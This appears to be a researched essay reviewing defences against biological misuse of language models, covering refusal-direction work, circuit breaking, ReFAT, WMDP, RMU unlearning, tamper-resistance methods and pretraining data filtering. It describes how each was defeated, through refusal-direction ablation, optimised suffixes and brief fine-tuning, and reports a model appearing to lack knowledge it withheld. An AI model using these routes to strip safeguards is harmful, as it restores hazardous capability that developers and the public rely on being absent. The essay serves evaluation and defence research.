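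A month later, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a modified attack had a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 16% and 10% for the same type of attack. The attack needs access to the model's internals, and Schwinn acknowledges that the result may not carry over directly to realistic misuse, but it shows that the original figures overstated the models' robustness to this type of attack.

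Latent adversarial training takes another approach. The trainer disturbs a model's activations in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely, and then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. Write h for the activations that a harmful request produces, d for a disturbance of limited size, and loss(h, y) for a number that is low when the model is likely to give answer y. Each round has two steps:

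1. Choose d to minimise loss(h + d, harmful answer).
2. Adjust the weights to minimise loss(h + d, refusal).

Researchers hope the model learns to resist attacks nobody has thought of yet, since many different prompts may disturb the activations in similar ways. They tested this on Llama-3-8B with prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Combining the method with similar training on disturbed inputs cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 7%, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Each training run took less than 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so a university group could afford it.

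Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, built a defence directly on Arditi and colleagues' finding. They first examined four popular jailbreak methods and found that all of them shift a model's activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the original value along that direction blocked the attacks. Their defence, ReFAT, therefore suppresses the refusal direction during training while teaching the model to refuse anyway, so that it learns to rely on other signs of harm. They compared several defences on Llama-3-8B:

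| Version of Llama-3-8B | Automated search for a jailbreaking suffix | Rewriting of the request by another model | Direct attack on the refusal direction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9 |
| More refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 65.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2 |

The middle columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. More refusal training barely reduced that share, while ReFAT reduced it much more, with little loss of general knowledge. ReFAT also needed about a tenth of the computation of latent adversarial training. However, the comparison comes from ReFAT's own developers, who found that some attacks still worked when the attacks led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. This fits the later finding that refusal directions can differ between languages.

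Latent adversarial training did poorly against the direct attack, and Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. The earlier, untargeted version concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. After an attack on its own refusal direction, the trained model refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original. The margins of error overlap, so the training may not have made the model worse, but it clearly did not help. Training that disturbed the model's text inputs instead of its deeper activations left 38% of refusals in place.

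A newer method, *HARC* (2026), fine-tunes a model to couple its separate harmfulness and refusal directions. This should make it harder for a jailbreak to suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

### What a text-only interface leaves out

A text-only interface does not let users see or alter activations, so they cannot locate a direction or test its effect on the model's behavior. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training also require changing the weights based on the model's internal activations. A standard fine-tuning service does not allow this, because it only trains the model's outputs to match example texts.

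A model's answers can also mislead a tester about what it knows. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Inside the model, the feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. Weakening one feature associated with refusal restored accuracy to 93%. A tester who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge it was withholding.

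This matters to biosecurity researchers because WMDP is also a multiple-choice test, though the format may have the opposite effect in other models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that making Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answer WMDP questions with a letter weakens refusal. If this holds, a WMDP score may show what such a model knows but give little indication of whether it would answer the same question in a conversation. The two results are compatible, since Goel and colleagues announced a harmful purpose before each question and tested different models.

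The Haiku experiment also shows that a developer can do this kind of work alone on private weights. Anthropic compared Haiku with its base model, before chat training, and found that the stated harmful intent did not affect the base model's answers. A company could also train its own models with circuit breaking or ReFAT. But it cannot provide an independent check on its own work. Yu and colleagues could compare their defence with latent adversarial training because Sheshadri and colleagues had posted their trained Llama model. Schwinn could correct the claims about circuit breaking because the models were available to attack. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary findings from a lab meeting, and no outside group can repeat the experiment on Haiku.

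### The dual-use objection

People can use the same findings to strip refusals from open models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of the open-weight text models in circulation specifically to disable safeguards. Later research can make this easier, even when its purpose is to understand refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, for example, found directions that suppressed refusal with less damage to the model's truthfulness than Arditi and colleagues' did, and they acknowledge that understanding refusal can inform better jailbreaks as well as better defences.

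Arditi and colleagues addressed the objection in their paper. They accepted that their method slightly lowers the bar for jailbreaking open models, but did not think it substantially changed the risk, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. They also argued that policymakers and researchers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were. The 2023 experiments support their point about fine-tuning. The thousands of altered models that Casper and colleagues describe are also weak evidence against this paper, because those models were fine-tuned, which doesn't require the refusal direction.

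ReFAT is the best evidence that publication helped defenders, and its four authors all listed an affiliation with Meta, which develops open-weight models. But resistance to jailbreaks is most useful when a model sits behind an interface, where prompts are the main line of attack. Anyone who downloads the same model can still fine-tune it. Publishing how refusal works therefore mostly helps protect closed models, and open-weight developers still need safeguards that do not depend on refusal, particularly for biological knowledge they do not want the model to have.

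## How were unlearning and tamper resistance tested?

Unlearning is meant to be a safeguard that does not depend on refusal. It aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as how dangerous viruses work, so that no wording of a request can extract it. In 2024 one large team published a benchmark for this kind of unlearning and a method that did well on it. Before the end of the year, other groups had shown that the method mostly hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Nearly all of this work used open-weight models small enough for a university group to run.

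### WMDP

Companies and governments were already testing models for hazardous knowledge, but most of these tests were private and covered only a few routes to a weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this secrecy held back research on removing the knowledge, because outsiders had no common measure of progress. The team came from the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit), the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and many universities. Four members had also worked on the 2023 hackathon about the 1918 influenza virus.

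The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000, or roughly $55 a question.

WMDP's questions test proxy knowledge because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general biology at the bottom, topics such as expert-level virology in the middle, and instructions for making a weapon at the top. The questions come from the middle level. A question may concern a precursor of something dangerous, a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger task. The biology questions follow the stages of a weapons project, but the team deliberately left some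 areas out. It also dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, although it comes from a single model and both tests are multiple choice. The team also warned that a model with a high score may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires.

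"The WMDP Benchmark" tested unlearning on three open-weight chat models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. It also put the benchmark's questions to the closed GPT-4, which got 82.2% of the biology questions right, but it could not test unlearning on GPT-4 because that requires changing the model's weights.

### How RMU works

The team's unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

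The trainer first needs two collections of text: a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers on the topics in WMDP. It excluded the WMDP questions because the aim was to remove a whole field of knowledge by training on a sample of it. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. The team had also collected general biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the two sets were very different, since training on a retain set too similar to the forget set could restore what the model was supposed to forget.

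Training then goes as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one and train the other.
2. Choose a layer, and draw a random direction u of length 1. Keep u the same throughout.
3. Run hazardous text through the trained copy, and measure how far its activations at that layer are from the point c·u, where c is a number the trainer sets.
4. Run ordinary text through both copies, and measure how far apart their activations are.
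5. Adjust the weights to make both distances smaller, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

In symbols, training minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss

where

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖²

Here t is a token, and new(t) and old(t) are its activations in the trained and frozen copies. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The number α sets how strongly training preserves the model's activations on ordinary text.

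Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8), c = 10 and α = 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr. The target for hazardous text is then (6, 8). If a hazardous token starts at (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. An ordinary token sits at (2, 1) in both copies, so the retain loss is 0 and the total loss is 61. After some updates, the hazardous token has moved to (5, 7), which cuts its squared distance to 1² + 1² = 2. The ordinary token has drifted to (2.05, 1), which adds 1,200 × 0.05² = 3 and brings the total to 5. If the ordinary token had drifted to (2.5, 1) instead, it would have added 300, for a total of 302. The large α therefore pushes training towards changes that affect hazardous text and almost nothing else.

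The target is random because its direction hardly matters. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described an earlier set of 4,157 questions and an earlier method called CUT, which pushed activations in a chosen, novice-like direction. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, regardless of their direction. Later layers apparently can't process such large activations, and the model produces gibberish.

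The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Of the three tried on Zephyr, the one that lowered the biology score most only got it down to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points. But RMU was not precise. After RMU, two of the three models fell to about the level of guessing on introductory virology, which a nursing student might ask about.

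Li and colleagues also tried to recover the unlearned knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answers from the model's activations, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search took fewer than 50 steps to find a suffix that jailbroke the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They took both results as signs that the knowledge was hard to recover, although they ran the suffix search on only two prompts.

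Li and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could undo RMU. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set. The model's score recovered. RMU changes only three of a model's layers, and they acknowledged that it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They wrote that RMU does not reduce the risks from open-weight models. They had designed it for closed models, whose provider can apply unlearning just before deploying the model.

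### Ten unrelated examples

Recovery after fine-tuning on the forget set is hard to interpret because the training may have either uncovered knowledge still in the model or taught the material again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning on text largely unrelated to the forgotten topics.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Princeton tested the copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and posted online. For comparison, they made two more versions of Zephyr. One used NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and the other had ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions in their tests. The safeguarded versions scored as follows.

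| Condition | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard intact | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten general-biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After erasing certain directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With an optimised text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Ten examples of general biology can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The model trained on the ten examples three times, one example at a time, for about 30 updates. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully. After ten examples, RMU, the method built specifically to remove knowledge, scored higher than plain refusal training. NPO held up best, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by about six points.

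The direction-erasing attack is adapted from the work on refusal. Andy Arditi, who had led the study of the single refusal direction, and Bilal Chughtai tried a similar attack on RMU in July 2024, four months after WMDP's release, and raised the score to 54.2%. Łucki and colleagues let the direction differ from layer to layer and fully recovered the score without changing any weights.

They also explain why the original tests had looked reassuring. Answers read from RMU's intermediate layers were still only 31.8% correct, so Li and colleagues' result with probes was correct. But a probe can find only what shows up in the activations, and RMU had scrambled those while leaving most of the weights untouched. The suffix search had failed because RMU's noise disrupted it. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and found text that worked across many questions.

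Some of the optimised texts restored most of the multiple-choice accuracy, but the model still could not hold a conversation. Others produced a fluent model that was often wrong and overconfident. For those attacks, the scores in the table overstate what someone could learn by talking to the model. The fine-tuning result is more worrying because the fine-tuned RMU model also kept its general knowledge.

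### Hidden knowledge or lost knowledge?

The experiment with ten examples depends on a judgement that general biology and the WMDP questions have little in common. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the overlap matters less. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that are almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years in which various 20th-century events happened. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. If the model answers correctly, it must have kept the information despite the unlearning.

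They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model gets 60% of the held-back questions right and the unlearned model gets 54%, the recovery rate is 90%. If unlearning removed the knowledge completely, the rate would still be about 42% (25 ÷ 60), because guessing among four options gives 25%.

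Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three ways of unlearning: RMU, training the model away from the correct facts, and training it on wrong answers. Their four datasets included a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They then retrained the models on 628 facts, going through them up to six times. Among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material, the recovery rate for everything learned in pretraining was above 88% with all three methods. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's general knowledge, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

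The exception was a dataset of invented people with random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. Two of the methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, though RMU again did poorly. Many unlearning studies use invented facts like these because they are convenient. Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, but their result suggests that these studies can greatly overstate how well a method would remove virology knowledge that the model learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

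Their test can prove that knowledge remains but not that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different place, so that recovering some facts does not help recover the others. The test also works only for separate facts. Much of a model's usefulness in a laboratory comes from skill at diagnosing problems, which is hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Training a model to resist tampering

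Some researchers tried to make fine-tuning fail. Representation Noising (RepNoise), a method from May 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning has less information to use. Deeb and Roger tested a RepNoise model that its developers had given them. They had to search longer for suitable training settings than in their other tests, but they eventually reached as high an accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original, unprotected model.

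*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known attempt at tamper resistance. Several of TAR's developers had also worked on WMDP. The method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. The developers applied it to Llama 3 8B to restrict knowledge about weapons and to protect refusals. They described TAR as the first method to withstand the demanding attacks they had chosen, and took it as evidence that tamper resistance was achievable.

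Deeb and Roger pointed out that TAR's own paper showed it to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA and takes little compute. Łucki and colleagues noted that TAR stopped some fine-tuning attacks but had no effect on others. This is a serious weakness because attackers can choose their method, so resisting most attacks helps only if the ones that still work require a lot of compute.

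In December 2024, four months after TAR appeared, Xiangyu Qi, who had also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning and refusals, published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with nine colleagues. Meanwhile, Zora Che and another group were testing eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU. According to Łucki and colleagues, an early version of that work found all eight vulnerable to existing attacks, to varying degrees. The full paper, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, appeared in February 2025 and concluded that both groups had shown that even defences designed to withstand tampering are easy to undo. Che and colleagues released 64 models so that others could study why some capabilities are harder to bring back than others.

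Some of the critics and defenders knew each other. The TAR paper thanks five of the ten researchers on Qi's team for discussions, and Domenic Rosati, the lead developer of RepNoise, helped write the early version of Che's paper.

### What released models contributed

RMU's main weaknesses were public within seven months of its release, and outside groups had challenged RepNoise and TAR within about five months. That is fast for science, and it depended on two kinds of openness.

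These tests relied on access both to competent open-weight models in general and to the defended models themselves. Deeb and Roger mostly applied the unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B themselves, which was possible because Meta had released the model and the methods were public. But when an outside group applies someone else's defence and then breaks it, the developers can reply that the group applied it badly. Łucki and colleagues avoided that objection by attacking the RMU model that Li and colleagues had posted. Deeb and Roger repeated their test on the same model and recovered most of the lost accuracy too. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method for removing dangerous knowledge release both the code and the treated models.

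This research did not require a frontier model. It used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that their developers had released for other reasons. A company could keep its best model private and still let outsiders test its defences by applying them to a small open model and releasing the result. However, a defence that fails at 8 billion parameters might not fail in a much larger model.

A company's own red team could have run all of these tests, since it would have had the weights and the tests needed little computing power. Insiders did find some of the faults. Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning undid RMU on cybersecurity, and the TAR team reported TAR's weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

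Still, the outside researchers found weaknesses that the original teams had missed. Li and colleagues tried one kind of suffix search, saw it fail and counted this in RMU's favour. Łucki and colleagues investigated why the search had failed and fixed it. The TAR team tested its method with what it considered rigorous red-teaming, but was still too optimistic. People who have spent months on a defence have less reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks it, and any one team has a limited number of ideas. An internal red team that is independent of the defence's developers would reduce the first problem but not the second, and its findings would help other companies only if its employer published them.

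*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested what their models could do with safeguards removed. Meta, for instance, generally did not report numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, were an exception, but OpenAI was about to release that model's weights. A developer that never plans to release its weights has much less need to know how well its safeguards resist tampering.

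Closed developers can still learn from outside tests. Li and colleagues recommended that companies that let customers fine-tune their models protect them by applying unlearning after the customer's training. Łucki and colleagues' result shows why the order matters, since a customer who fine-tuned an already unlearned model on a few harmless biology examples might unintentionally restore the hazardous knowledge.

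### Unlearning in 2026

Researchers have kept proposing defences that act after pretraining. AntiDote, like TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers. LoX aims to make safety training more robust to later fine-tuning, and another approach tries to lock a model by deforming the mathematical structure of its weights. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* challenged the robustness of such defences.

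WMDP and RMU remain standard points of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, the model that Li and colleagues used more than two years earlier, and on the even smaller Phi-1.5B. The new method suppresses knowledge better than RMU, with lower scores on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and it limits side effects better, with slightly higher scores on MMLU. Those improvements may be worth having in a closed model. But RMU's original scores were also good, and they gave little indication of what ten examples of general biology would do.

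The best post-training methods can bring a model's score on hazardous topics close to chance with little loss of its other abilities, but they don't reliably keep it there once someone else has the weights. Casper and colleagues draw on broader evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. It may be more promising to keep hazardous material out of pretraining, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

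## Why do data-filtering experiments need an open training stack?

To test whether filtering pretraining data works, a researcher has to compare the filtered model with one trained the same way on the unfiltered data. Someone has to train that second model, so a filtering experiment needs much more than released weights.

### Matched training runs

A finished model comes from one training run on one collection of text. Its weights contain no record of which documents were in that collection, and nobody can reliably remove the effect of particular documents after training. Unlearning methods try to do this, but they mostly leave the knowledge in place.

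Comparing models from different developers is a poor way to measure the effect of filtering. On 868 of WMDP's biology questions, Llama 3.1 8B gets 65% right, and a slightly smaller model trained on filtered text gets 34%. A version of the smaller model trained in the same way on unfiltered text gets 43%. The filter therefore accounts for only 9 points of the 31-point gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Llama's much longer training.

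These figures come from *Deep Ignorance*, which ten researchers at EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published in August 2025 and presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They trained the twin models themselves and kept the size, design and settings the same, so only the training text differed. They can therefore attribute the difference in results to filtering.

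OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but the model did no worse in biology than expected. Perhaps the filter missed a lot, or perhaps the tests covered topics it was never meant to remove. Anyone can download gpt-oss and test it, but they can't measure how it would have done without the filter because they have no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues add that filtering results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it.

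EleutherAI had spent years publishing text collections and training code, which are much of what matched runs need. It built its 2023 Pythia models in a range of sizes for studying how language models change during training and as they get larger. The team trained on about 410 million documents from DCLM, an open collection of English web pages that other researchers had selected for quality.

Few groups outside companies do this kind of work. *Deep Ignorance* attributes this to the cost, which has kept out academics and nonprofits, while companies that can afford it have commercial reasons not to describe their training data and fear copyright lawsuits if they do.

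### The filter

The filter had to be cheap, since it would run on hundreds of millions of documents. It works in two stages.

1. A program looks for terms from a list of 6,178 scientific keywords. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the web pages.
2. A small language model, ModernBERT-Large, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain proxy knowledge. The filter removes those above a set threshold.

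The keywords came from research papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as proxy knowledge. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to search 15,231 of these papers for terms that would be unusual in ordinary text, and then to check the list. They trained a ModernBERT classifier on about 198,000 documents, including papers that another Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Without these rewritten versions, the classifier might have learned to recognise journal papers and missed the same information in a lecture transcript.

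In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but roughly half of the documents it flagged had none. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their "strong" filter removes every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. Their "weak" filter does the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it also uses the classifier and keeps about half of the flagged documents.

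Building and running the full two-stage filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The filter used a larger share of chip time, presumably because the chips did little arithmetic for much of the filtering run. That run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the 15,632 needed to train one model. But one pass of the filter can serve any number of models.

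### What the models learned

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM. The last 50 billion were half new web pages and half more specialised text, such as academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions. The team put more science into this last stage than is usual, so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference. Both filters removed the same 8.42% of documents in the first stage. In the second, the strong filter removed 9.36% and the weak filter removed 4.96%. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models were trained on some of their remaining text twice.

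The effect was hard to measure because many WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the four answer options. The team dropped those 405, which left the 868 questions mentioned above. They also made a version in which they compute the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so that it never sees the options side by side, and count the most probable answer as its choice. Guessing would score 25% in either version.

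| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without the 405 easy questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, with the options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

When the answer options are hidden, the filtered models score at about chance. They still score above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, either because they kept some knowledge or because they used shortcuts the team had missed. General ability hardly changed, although the strong filter removed almost a tenth of the training documents.

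Differences of a few points between the two filters probably mean little. The weak filter's higher general average, for example, comes mostly from a seven-point gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which has no obvious connection with virology. The released collection has one model per filter setting, so readers can't tell how much two runs on identical text would differ by chance. The drop of about 8 to 12 points on WMDP is more convincing, partly because it also appeared with the other filter combinations the team tried.

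Another possible explanation was that filtering had removed practice questions along with the biology, making the models worse at taking tests. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them remained.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did about as well as filtering when the model's weights were left unchanged. The two defences performed differently when the team attacked them.

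In the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 papers that WMDP's developers had collected for unlearning, which took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. None of the ten earlier studies of such attacks that they list went beyond 3,000 steps. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they finished clearly below the unfiltered model's starting level.

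The University of Oxford (2025) announced that filtering had "proved resilient even under sustained adversarial attack", but the research team is more careful. It counts a model as tamper-resistant if the model still scores lower than the unfiltered one after the attack, so a model that had recovered most of its lost knowledge would still count. The team also does not expect filtering to hold against an unlimited amount of good data.

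Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores at all. The first result fits the earlier finding that ten unrelated examples can largely undo unlearning. Unrelated text can uncover knowledge that a safeguard has hidden, but a filtered model never learned that knowledge in the first place. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own business is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

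One attack worked better than the team expected. Disturbing the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores considerably, but not their scores with the options hidden. The team suspects that the disturbance taught the models a trick for answering multiple-choice questions and did not reveal any knowledge of biology.

Filtering does not protect against every kind of harm. Another group had trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with toxic and other harmful text and one without, and the *Deep Ignorance* team attacked both. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. The team's explanation is that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no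 particular facts. Casper and colleagues interpret the wider evidence similarly, but add that filtering out narrower scientific topics has not given durable protection. A developer probably has to remove a whole field to get that protection.

### When the information is in the prompt

A model may still be able to use information that was filtered out of its training data if the prompt supplies it. To test this, the team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's papers. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract containing the answer in the open-book version. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version.

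This gap is serious because many AI systems can now search the web. The team replied in 2025 that a person could search for easily found information without a model's help. That was reasonable for chatbots that mainly explained what they found, but it is less reassuring for agents that can carry out long technical tasks from documents, because a person may be able to find a paper but lack the skill to use it.

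Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model partly closes this gap. The team found that the model could no longer answer the open-book questions reliably, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the topic wherever the information comes from. The combination also resisted prompts with worked examples and attacks on activations better than either defence alone. However, an attacker with the weights can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then supply the documents, and no model in the study withstood this combined attack.

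For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A provider could filter dual-use biology out of the model's training data, keep it in a separate database and let the model read from it only in approved users' sessions. A vaccine researcher would then get help that an anonymous user would not.

Besides keeping the model ignorant, the team tried teaching it falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite WMDP's papers in two ways. One version replaced technical details with errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be slower to learn the right ones.

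Training on the false documents mostly didn't work. The models learned slightly more slowly under attack on the multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests the false documents didn't help and sometimes raised the models' scores. The team suspects that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors probably didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs.

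### What it costs to undo

The team reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. *Tamper Resistance Is a Moving Target We Might Not Hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200, or just under $6 per chip-hour.

It is unclear, though, whether the 17 hours were for one attack or for all four on a model. The original training offers a check. It got through 550 billion tokens in 15,632 chip-hours, so at the same speed 305 million tokens would take

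15,632 × 305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 8.7 chip-hours

which is almost exactly a quarter of 34. Either the 17 hours covered four attacks, at about $50 each, or they covered one attack that ran at a quarter of the speed, which is plausible because two chips may train a model of this size less efficiently than the 128 that the team used for pretraining. Estimates of $50 and $200 could therefore describe the same experiment, even before allowing for differences in rental prices.

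Both figures are also only lower limits on the cost of reversing the filter, because the models withstood this attack. An upper limit is the cost of training the unfiltered model from scratch, which would be about $92,000 at the same hourly price. The essay uses the same kind of upper limit and says the real cost is probably lower, because an attacker needs only the relevant text and not everything else a model learns from.

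Nobody would pay either amount to reverse the filtering in this model, because Llama 3.1 8B is free to download and gets 72% of all the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 53% for the unfiltered version of this model. The price of reversal would start to matter if every developer of strong open-weight models filtered its data, leaving attackers with no better model to use.

Even then, the barrier would shrink over time. The essay estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.4 a year if only hardware improves, and by about 4.2 if training methods also improve. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, breaking it today would have to cost about $27,000 on the first assumption and about $700,000 on the second. The essay acknowledges that its figures are for a small model and that nobody has measured how they change with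 size, which would take scaling studies.

*Deep Ignorance* largely concedes that computing is a weak barrier, since someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for little extra money. It argues that data will be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the paper suggests that gathering good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Text that is actually dangerous should be even harder to get than WMDP's harmless substitutes.

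I would expect this to be true of the most sensitive knowledge, but the WMDP figure is weak support for it.

Much of that money presumably went on writing and checking exam questions, whereas the fine-tuning text consisted of published papers, which are much cheaper to collect. The team also acknowledges that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does to a safeguard.

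### What the experiment used

The inputs came from many places, and they were not all equally open.

| Input | Purpose | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's architecture and EleutherAI's training code | Building and training the models | Public |
| DCLM, Wikipedia and other text collections | Training text | Public |
| WMDP's questions | Measuring proxy knowledge | Public |
| WMDP's labelled biology papers | Building the filter and attacking the models | On application |
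| Llama 3.3 70B | Listing keywords and labelling about 75,000 web pages | Open weights |
| ModernBERT-Large | Second stage of the filter | Open weights |
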